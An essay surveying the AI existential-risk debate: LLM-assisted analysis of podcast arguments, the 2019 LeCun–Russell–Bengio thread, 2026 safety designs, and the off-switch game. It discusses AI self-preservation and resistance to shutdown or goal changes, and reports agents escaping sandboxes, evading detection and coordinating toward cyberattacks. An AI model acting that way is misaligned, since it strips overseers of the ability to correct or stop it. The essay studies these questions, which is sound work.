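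If social media makes the argument worse, we should expect participants to rarely change their minds in public, and contact with opponents may even harden their views. Those who do change their minds should mostly be responding to arguments they met elsewhere, or moving with their own side. Informed people should drop out over time, starting with the uncertain ones, who gain least from an audience that likes confidence.

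Social media debate probably leaves onlookers thinking that the other side is more foolish and more extreme than it is. After reading a Twitter exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, one commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* decided that LeCun was a troll with no thought-out position on AI risk, although he had debated the subject at length with Stuart Russell four years earlier. Another reader, commenting on *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity*, disliked LeCun's Twitter persona so much that they set out to study his views elsewhere, which few onlookers are likely to do.

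## The case that the platform is not the main obstacle

Moving the argument off X might not bring the two sides much closer. Safety researchers and skeptics disagree about how AI will develop and what could make it fail, and a polite private conversation wouldn't settle those questions. On this view, mockery and short posts make the argument unpleasant, but people would still disagree without them.

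The main evidence is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which studies interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. These typically last two to three hours, so guests don't have to fit an argument into a post, and they usually have no opponent in the room. If they still contradict each other, short posts can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

### How the researchers took the arguments apart

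The interviews come from the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the reading. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, dividing the work in the same way. This produced 1,943 conclusions on subjects from jobs to weapons.

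Each premise belongs to one of five types: a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition, or a value judgment. The models also added premises that a guest needed but had not stated. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, said that guaranteeing its safety would be like keeping hugely complex software free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

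Two doctoral students checked the results for 30 randomly chosen summaries. They extracted the arguments themselves, then judged the models' versions. In the first round, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In the second, which used newer output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from the summaries, so they would not have caught mistakes the models made when summarizing the interviews.

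### What the two sides disagree about

The models rated 87 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, and the researchers dropped 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. For each of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. They judged that nobody could in 7,526 pairs (82.0%).

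The equivalent figure was 36.9% for AI's effect on jobs and 25.7% for its effect on human relationships. Many people who seem to disagree about AI companions are therefore making compatible claims. But most people who seem to disagree about existential risk do contradict each other, which is evidence against that dispute being mostly a misunderstanding.

Koçak and colleagues then used the models to look for premises that clashed. Some clashes depend on others. For example, Ana and Ben might disagree about whether engineers will have time to fix mistakes only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The researchers call a clash a root if it doesn't depend on another. The table shows how often each type of premise appeared in the conflicting arguments about existential risk, and how often it was the root of a disagreement.

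| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Improving AI systems makes them easier to control | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
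| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Claims about causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreements but only 39% of the premises. Guests mention plenty of facts, but their disagreements start from facts much less often than this would suggest. Twelve guests argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue them in ways that left no place for humans. On the optimistic side, ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others thought AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve, much as Ben argues about the off switch.

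Values were the root of only about one disagreement in nine. The method does find more of them in other debates, such as the one about relationships, where they made up 29.6% of roots. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for example, didn't dispute that an AI companion might make people less lonely, but thought real human contact was preferable.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In separate interviews, Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, three of which were root disagreements.

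The first root disagreement is about how AI will develop. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through systems as smart as a cat and then smarter ones, with engineers adding safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with people who want to misuse them. All four lesser disagreements depend on this one. In one of them, about analogies, LeCun compares AI to turbojets, which engineers made safer over decades, and Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

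LeCun also thinks that many groups will build AI, so good systems could be used against rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. The models counted these as two more roots, but both clash with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The seven clashes therefore come down to two questions that studying turbojets would not help answer: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover if the safeguards failed.

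A root is not always a crux, though. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, so he could give up his forecast of gradual progress and still rely on the history of countermeasures. Each step of Yampolskiy's argument depends on the one before it. If he came to believe that people could recover from any failure, he would have much less reason to demand a perfect guarantee. Recovery therefore looks like a crux for him, but someone would have to ask him to be sure.

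LeCun and Yampolskiy may also be closer to agreement than the models' output suggests. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet most people consider the risk manageable. LeCun could say the same about AI, and Yampolskiy would then have to explain what level of safety short of a guarantee he would accept. Koçak and colleagues offer a method for finding good questions, but the participants still have to answer them. The researchers acknowledge that clarifications and concessions in a real exchange can resolve some clashes and create others.

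Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk can't be tested, and that they contradict themselves by assuming an AI able to destroy the world but limited enough to be derailed by a bug. Yudkowsky described a specific path to disaster in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes to a computing cluster with weaker controls and improves itself unobserved. The models labeled one root of the disagreement factual and the other causal, but Koçak and colleagues see a dispute about what kind of claim is admissible. Sorting disagreements into the five types can hide such disputes, and a forecast that comes true may not settle them.

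### How much the podcast can show

One host chose the guests, and they tend to talk about science and technology. People who object to the whole subject of existential risk because it takes attention from present harms might disagree more about values. The study also covers only the reasons guests gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

The models' guesses about unstated premises matter a lot here, because across all subjects 76.0% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated, and guests left 42.5% of value judgments unstated. If the models tend to miss unstated values, disputes about values will look rarer than they are.

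The students also checked only the extraction of arguments. The main finding depends on the comparison of opposing arguments, and for that step Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other. When the models identified the same clash about existential risk, they assigned it the same type 84.6% of the time. Random errors at the rate this implies would not turn 11% into 40%, but a bias shared by all three models would not show up as disagreement.

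The finding has some independent support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes months of joint work between opponents. According to Koçak and colleagues, that work also traced the disagreement mainly to differences over causes and forecasts. Because the methods were so different, the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

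### When forecasts come due

If people disagree about forecasts, later events should settle part of the argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

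Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

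Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He also chose which predictions to score. But he gave himself a poor score for one of his own forecasts, in which he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at only 7%.

The results count against skeptics like Marcus, who doubt how much current methods can do, but much less against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who mainly doubt that institutions can absorb AI quickly. In a 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they therefore say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. Todd's scoring even gives them some support, because most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

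Narayanan and Kapoor make some risky predictions, although a theory that survives every breakthrough may sound impossible to test. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also want better measurements of how quickly people are adopting AI, since the two sides disagree even about that.

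Sometimes both sides make the same forecast. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence, disagree "wildly" with Narayanan and Kapoor about the long run. But Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes a two-day workshop in July 2025 where people from both teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both teams expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, although the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed.

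Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The teams could argue about whether mathematics counts as science, or how much human help is too much. Either way, a result that surprises both teams gives onlookers little reason to prefer one team over the other.

A good record on short-term questions may not show who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. For the results that AI achieved on four tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given 24.6%. But across the 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk. Those questions also covered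 subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so they are a weak test of judgment about AI. The finding is still a reason not to assume that whoever predicted the AI results best is also right about extinction.

Rapid progress doesn't settle the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, so the last step looks like a leap even though the doubling time never changed. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts. LeCun could call such progress gradual, while Yampolskiy could say it leaves too little time for safeguards. Their disagreement about recovery is even harder to settle, because people can learn something from small failures, but Yampolskiy's claim is about a failure so large that nobody would be left to learn from it.

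### How to tell whether the platform matters

People can disagree because they have different causal models and still argue worse on X than they would elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's experience suggests that the format matters, although the format that worked badly for them was the long essay. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a detailed response to their work. They thought he was sincere but mostly talked past them. One of his cruxes was whether AI will start to improve itself. They had barely mentioned this, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology.

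Moderated conversations, tried eight to ten times in a year, have been more successful. Participants can clear up misunderstandings immediately, and they feel freer to ask stupid questions because they edit the conversation before publishing it. These conversations seem to have helped the two sides understand each other, but they still disagree about the long run. A fair test of X would therefore have to measure understanding separately from agreement.

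Researchers could recruit pairs of people like Ana and Ben and randomly assign them to argue in public threads on X or in private, moderated conversations. Before and after, each person would estimate the chance of catastrophe, describe the other's view and rate the other's honesty. If the two groups had similar results on all three measures, the platform would not be the main obstacle. If estimates stayed equally far apart in both groups but the people on X misdescribed and distrusted their opponents more, X would be making the argument worse without having caused the disagreement. If the people who talked privately also moved much closer in their estimates, X would be a barrier to agreement.

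Someone could also apply Koçak and colleagues' method to the podcast guests' posts on X and compare them with interviews from around the same time. If the guests disagreed over the same premises in both places, the platform would be leaving the disagreement mostly unchanged. If the posts contained many more disputes about values, the platform would probably be changing what people argue about.

Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes about causes and forecasts "may harden into conflicts of identity and value". If X contributes to this, disputes about values should grow faster among people who argue there often than among similar people who don't. New evidence would then resolve less of the disagreement each year, no matter how accurate the forecasts became.

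## Do public threads reveal what the sides disagree about? The 2019 Facebook exchange

Ana and Ben's argument about the off switch is a simplified version of one that began on Facebook on September 26, 2019. Yann LeCun had shared "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in Scientific American that he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They attributed the human survival instinct to evolution, which AI never had to go through.

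Several prominent researchers replied in the comments, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. This thread was more likely than most to reveal the cruxes of the disagreement, because the participants were experts who wrote at length and answered each other directly, and Bengio acted as an informal moderator.

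### The coffee robot

Elliot Olds, a commenter, raised the main objection. Like Ana, he thought that even an AI with a harmless goal, such as making money on the stock market, would resist being shut down and seek power. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Olds said that LeCun had often written about AI risk but had never directly addressed this argument.

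Russell supported Olds with a simple mathematical example. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the human has a probability p of switching the robot off. If the robot doesn't press the button, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it does, it gets 1, which is better whenever p is above zero. But this assumes that pressing the button carries no penalty. If the penalty is k, the expected reward for pressing is 1 − k, so the robot presses only when p is greater than k. With a 1% chance of a switch-off and a penalty of 0.5 for harming someone, the robot doesn't press the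 button.

Much of the thread was implicitly about the size of k. Zador thought attacking humans would carry a high penalty because they would retaliate, and LeCun thought designers would deliberately build one in. Russell doubted that anyone could set the right penalty for every harmful act. Zador unintentionally illustrated the difficulty when he said that a very powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming humans would not prevent this, which Russell pointed out people also wanted to avoid.

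### Cars without brakes

Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer Russell, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry. Some of these reasons got a serious response and others got none.

| LeCun's point | Response in the thread |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on | None |
| Designers would have to be very stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards | Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, said there were too many caveats to write down; Russell said that people already build machines with the wrong goals |
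| Designers can add safeguards when unforeseen problems appear | Bengio said that a smarter machine might foil them, and that they might have too little time |
| Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack | None |
| A second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power | Russell called the defensive proposals "terrifying"; Bengio took him to mean that the defenders could have the wrong goals too |

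LeCun's point about the delivered coffee was a partial concession. In his article, he had treated self-preservation as something a machine would have only if somebody built it in. He now accepted that the robot could have a temporary reason to survive, but thought this would be easy to manage. He said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well and considered it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant engineers set moronic goals. He added that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody would be stupid enough to build them.

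Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also thought it would be odd to build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life, but she called value alignment an unsolved research problem. Russell replied that people build misaligned machines all the time, because the usual approach in AI assumes that the designer knows the right objective and can fix it in advance. His example was social media software that maximizes clicks.

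LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because a system that reached billions of people had been given the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. They agreed about what Facebook had done but disagreed about whether it was evidence that designers choose bad objectives or that they can fix them.

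Russell also challenged LeCun's claim that an existential threat has to be explicitly designed as one. Nobody designed climate change, he said, yet fossil-fuel companies pursuing profit had outmaneuvered the rest of humanity for decades. This was probably his best example of a fault that people noticed but failed to correct. In his later comments, LeCun discussed Facebook again but never mentioned the climate.

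The thread was also personal. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, and he pasted in the passage, in which Russell said that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". Russell sarcastically thanked Zador for showing that 2 + 2 is not 4. Zador responded with a better analogy. If the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 are a solution, but not a natural one. He thought the murderous coffee robot was that kind of solution.

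### Bengio's summary

Bengio then summarized the disagreement. LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build in an urge to dominate. Russell replied that harmful behavior could arise without such an urge, from goals that didn't quite match human values. LeCun and Zador trusted safeguards to correct the mismatch, while Russell feared that a powerful AI would exploit whatever mismatch remained.

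Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, while Russell might not. The dispute would then be partly about how much risk is acceptable. His suggestion was worth following up, but none of the three men gave a number or told him whether he was right.

Bengio's summary brought out some agreement. Zador accepted much of it and said value alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun corrected the description of his defensive machines, saying he wanted them to police other AI systems and have no authority over people. Bengio conceded that people have more control over machines than over each other, because they can design a machine's objective.

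But Bengio worried that an AI smarter than people might stop them from setting its objectives. LeCun proposed using an equally powerful AI to set them, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces something, such as images, and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio objected that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other program trains against it, that program learns to produce the one output the judge rates highest. LeCun didn't answer this objection, and a version of it came up again in 2026.

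Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. Better objectives wouldn't solve that problem, and the discussion soon went back to machines.

LeCun eventually wrote his own list of points on which "perhaps we agree". He wrote that designers can't predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, correct bad effects as they emerge and teach it better behavior through simple interaction. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems whose objectives were both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio replied that more capable agents are better at cheating and that their mistakes do more harm, which might leave little time to react.

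### How close they came to a crux

The thread began with whether a machine needs a built-in survival instinct. LeCun partly conceded this point in his first long comment and remained just as confident, so his view didn't depend on it. He still thought that drives which only serve another goal are weaker than built-in ones, and cited orangutans, which he said don't try to dominate. If someone had disproved that claim about drives, he could still have relied on safeguards.

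The disagreement is much more likely to be about whether people can correct faults as they appear. If LeCun came to believe that a powerful AI would prevent people from changing its objective, he would expect most of his proposed remedies to fail. Russell would have much less reason to insist on getting the objective right in advance if he came to believe that people could always correct such systems.

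LeCun wrote "(somehow)" because he couldn't see why an objective would become impossible to modify. The coffee robot example suggests a reason. If its owner decides to make it fetch tea instead, the robot will no longer fetch coffee, so judged by its current goal, a change of goal is as bad as being switched off. Bengio came close to saying this when he worried about an AI foiling its designers, but nobody made the connection explicit or asked LeCun whether he accepted it.

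Russell also wanted to change how people specify objectives, by building machines that are uncertain about what humans want and so leave things alone when in doubt. LeCun preferred an explicit objective that people could update, with a trainable part. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether later correction will work. LeCun also doubted that anyone could settle such matters yet. Without a plausible design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he similarly called the question of how to design objectives "a little too abstract".

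The thread contained enough material for a careful reader to find the crux of the disagreement, though the participants never agreed on one. Some LessWrong readers described the dispute more clearly than the participants had. One observed that both sides wanted safeguards but disagreed about whether ordinary AI development would produce them in time. Another thought the two sides differed in method. LeCun seemed to trust researchers to tinker, notice problems and fix them, while Russell wanted a theory that would rule out the worst problems beforehand.

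### What readers made of it

Alex Turner had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove mathematically when instrumental convergence occurs, and wished he had finished before the thread appeared. In LessWrong's later review of the best posts of that year, he called the debate "really, really confused". He didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind, and he wouldn't have used the thread to introduce a newcomer to the subject.

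His main complaint was that nobody had noticed what they should be estimating. He thought they needed to describe the environment and the objectives a machine might plausibly have, then ask how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy, or that a machine would learn to seek it in training. For the coffee robot, this means asking how often p exceeds k across many possible objectives and situations, which one example can't show.

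Turner was right that the participants moved too easily between "this can happen" and "this will usually happen". Russell proved that a machine can have a reason to disable a human without built-in malice, but not that real machines usually will. LeCun's orangutan example has the same weakness. As Turner pointed out, it suggests that some intelligent creatures don't seek power, but not that future AI will resemble them. Turner's calculation would not have settled the whole dispute, because LeCun expected designers to choose objectives carefully. He could accept that most possible objectives are dangerous and still expect people to pick a safe one.

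Others valued the record more. One reviewer said it helped them understand that some experts aren't worried because they expect alignment to be easy and think other controls can cover any gaps. It also moved this reviewer, who had not taken part in the debate, towards thinking that the greatest danger comes from subtle faults, since people would notice obvious ones. Another reader disliked how often the participants talked past each other but was glad to know that experts sometimes argue this way.

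Most of these readers relied on a copy of the thread that someone had posted to LessWrong, with typos corrected and the comments in a readable order. One reader, who would never otherwise have found the exchange, was grateful for the copy and called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate". More than 30 later posts and comments link to the copy, including one from 2023 that calls for a public adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

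### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

By 2023 Bengio had become much more worried. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reports that he and LeCun debated on Facebook again that October, after LeCun urged experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up.

Meanwhile, LeCun developed the "safeguard terms" he had mentioned in 2019. In lecture slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) called for "objective-driven" AI that is safe by design and doesn't rely on fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model's behavior). In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that designers could hard-wire objectives so that a system could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He repeated his aircraft comparison, and the editors added that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers.

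In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues instead proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would be like a weather model, which predicts rain but has no goal of causing or preventing it.

Both men presented their ideas at a workshop in Montreal on February 5, 2026. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, Bengio proposed a way to measure whether a predictor behaves like an agent. The measure is the probability of achieving some goal when people use the predictor, minus the probability of achieving it without any prediction. The predictor counts as an agent if the difference exceeds a set threshold. To keep the difference low, he would train the system only to explain past data and never reward it for the consequences of its predictions.

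LeCun described a system that uses a model of the world to predict what each possible action would do, then searches for the action that best meets its objective. The guardrails apply during that search, so the system rejects any action it predicts would break them. He contrasted this with chatbots, where some prompt can always defeat the safety training.

Later that month Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and LeCun objected in a public post, which the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. According to LeCun, Bengio wanted AI to make predictions without any goal, because goals could give it dangerous drives. LeCun rejected this premise because he thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are "intrinsically unsafe", but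 he blamed their lack of objectives, which leaves them merely imitating the people who wrote their training text. As a remedy, he proposed building systems that can only fulfill the goals people give them, within guardrails.

Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "objective". Bengio's predictor has a training objective, which is to find the explanation that best fits the data, but he wants it to have no preferences about what happens in the world. LeCun's claim that useful systems need objectives is therefore a weak objection to the predictor, but a fair challenge to anyone who wants an AI that acts.

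Bengio had already addressed that challenge at the Montreal workshop, where he called the predictor a building block for agents whose goals humans would control. LeCun's reading was incomplete, partly because Bengio's presentations had concentrated on predictors without goals. In an April interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, Bengio admitted that he could have communicated the predictor's role better.

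Bengio then described how the predictor could guide an agent. For each possible action, it would estimate the probability of achieving both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would choose based on those estimates. This is surprisingly close to LeCun's design. In both, the agent would use a model to predict the consequences of an action, judge those consequences against a goal, and reject actions that look unsafe.

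They still differ on whether the safety check can be trusted. LeCun says his system must obey its guardrails by construction. But such a system is only guaranteed to avoid actions it predicts will be harmful. Suppose a robot is forbidden to take any action that it predicts has more than a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. If its model badly underestimates the danger of one unusual action, the robot can take that action without breaking the rule. If the action is also a quick way to reach the goal, the robot's search will tend to find it.

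Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks always make some mistakes and that a clever agent could find the cases its guardrail judges wrongly. He wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer safely. His worry about the guardrail is similar to the one he raised in 2019, when he warned against training a program to satisfy a fixed judge. LeCun could reply that engineers will improve the model whenever they find such errors, but that again raises the question of whether they will find them in time.

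### Two explanations of the same incidents

By 2026, some of the misbehavior was no longer hypothetical. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain such agents. He made the comment in an interview with Fortune, where Forlini's (2026) *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* reported his confidence about humanity's survival.

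Both explanations can be true, because a leaky sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it tried. LeCun's February post suggests how he might explain why it tried, since he already considered language models unsafe imitators of people. He can treat the incidents as evidence against language models and stay confident in objective-driven systems. The behavior of current AI may not be his crux, just as Ben could blame a disabled off switch on one faulty design. A better test would be whether a system built to LeCun's specification found ways around its guardrails.

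LeCun's recent statements are not fully consistent. In Seoul on October 12, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. At the Montreal workshop, he had said that some prompt could always defeat this kind of training. He could mean that fine-tuning is good enough for today's models but not for more powerful ones, though only he could confirm this.

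### Whether the threads deserve credit

The dispute became more precise after 2019, when the participants argued about whether a coffee-fetching robot would want to survive and whether anyone would be foolish enough to build one without safeguards. By 2026, LeCun and Bengio had each described a type of system, where its goals would come from and how it would reject unsafe actions, so a reader can compare the designs and ask what would make each one fail.

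Most of that work seems to have happened elsewhere. In the Facebook thread, LeCun mentioned several earlier talks in which he had promoted part of his approach, giving AI a trainable objective. Bengio developed his proposal in papers and mathematical work. The 2026 post identified a disagreement about goals but passed over Bengio's plan for building agents, which he explained more fully in a long interview.

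Bengio also does not say that a thread changed his mind about the danger. He told Wiblin that he had known the safety arguments for more than a decade and had read Russell's book in 2019, but believed that dangerous AI was too far away to matter much. He also wanted to feel good about his own work. ChatGPT made the danger seem close, and he could not ignore it because he loved his children. He then talked to people who thought everything would be fine, hoping that one of them could reassure him. Those conversations improved his understanding of the arguments, but nobody convinced him.

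The 2019 thread may still have influenced Bengio. In it, he praised Russell's idea that an AI should estimate its own uncertainty and avoid actions that might hurt people, and he now wants Scientist AI to reject questions when its answers would be unreliable. But he could have taken the idea from Russell's book, so the resemblance is weak evidence. It is easier to show that the thread helped readers, because they could study the objections, and what went unanswered, at their own pace.

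## Do public threads correct misreadings? The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the 2019 Facebook thread, Stuart Russell argued for machines that are uncertain about what people want. He had already helped express this idea mathematically in a 2016 paper whose first author was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at Berkeley and now at MIT. Hadfield-Menell says that people from the LessWrong community spent the next ten years telling him why the paper didn't solve the alignment problem, though he had never thought it did.

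He made this complaint on X and argued about it for several days with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. This was in about 2025, as one participant placed the argument roughly two years after the release of GPT-4. The dispute is a good test of whether public threads correct misreadings, because anyone can look up what the paper claims and the person who felt misread was there to object.

### Paperclips and staples

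*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a machine watches someone act and works out what they are trying to achieve. First, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might start wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. Second, the method assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible, but someone who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

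They therefore describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither has an explicit instruction to do so.

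In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. But a robot that expects this behavior learns only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at the start, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

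The example shows that a robot can be wrong to assume that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, because that assumption gives people a reason to demonstrate it differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert ones.

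### A language or a solution

Hadfield-Menell says he meant the game as a language for stating alignment problems precisely and comparing ways to deal with them. The result about teaching fits that description, since it exposes a weakness in an existing method without showing how to build a safe machine. His critics thought he was proposing to make advanced AI safe by having it play the game with people, and they argued that this would fail.

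The paper gives each reading some support. It offers a "formal definition" of the alignment problem, calls the game a framework, and describes programming both players to follow one coordinated plan as "clearly infeasible in reality". But it also derives an algorithm, and it ends by recommending machines that provably converge to the right purpose as "the best solution". Later work also supported both readings. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty of solving the game by an exponential factor. Hadfield-Menell and Russell were co-authors, and a reader could easily take an effort to solve the game faster as a sign that somebody planned to use it.

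Much of the dispute came from another paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, "The Off-Switch Game". In it, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks, and the human allows only good plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does best by asking.

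But if the robot is 99.99% sure that the plan is good, asking gains it only 0.001, and even a tiny delay could outweigh that. Researchers at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, use this point to argue that once the robot has learned everything it can about human preferences, it no longer has a reason to let people switch it off, even if what it has learned is wrong. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

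In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander explained this objection and printed Russell's replies next to Yudkowsky's. Russell said that an AI would become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He added that an AI whose goal was off by 0.1% would probably still leave people much better off than their own efforts would. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if its answer is wrong, and that it could foresee this and resist in advance. Alexander thought their crux was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

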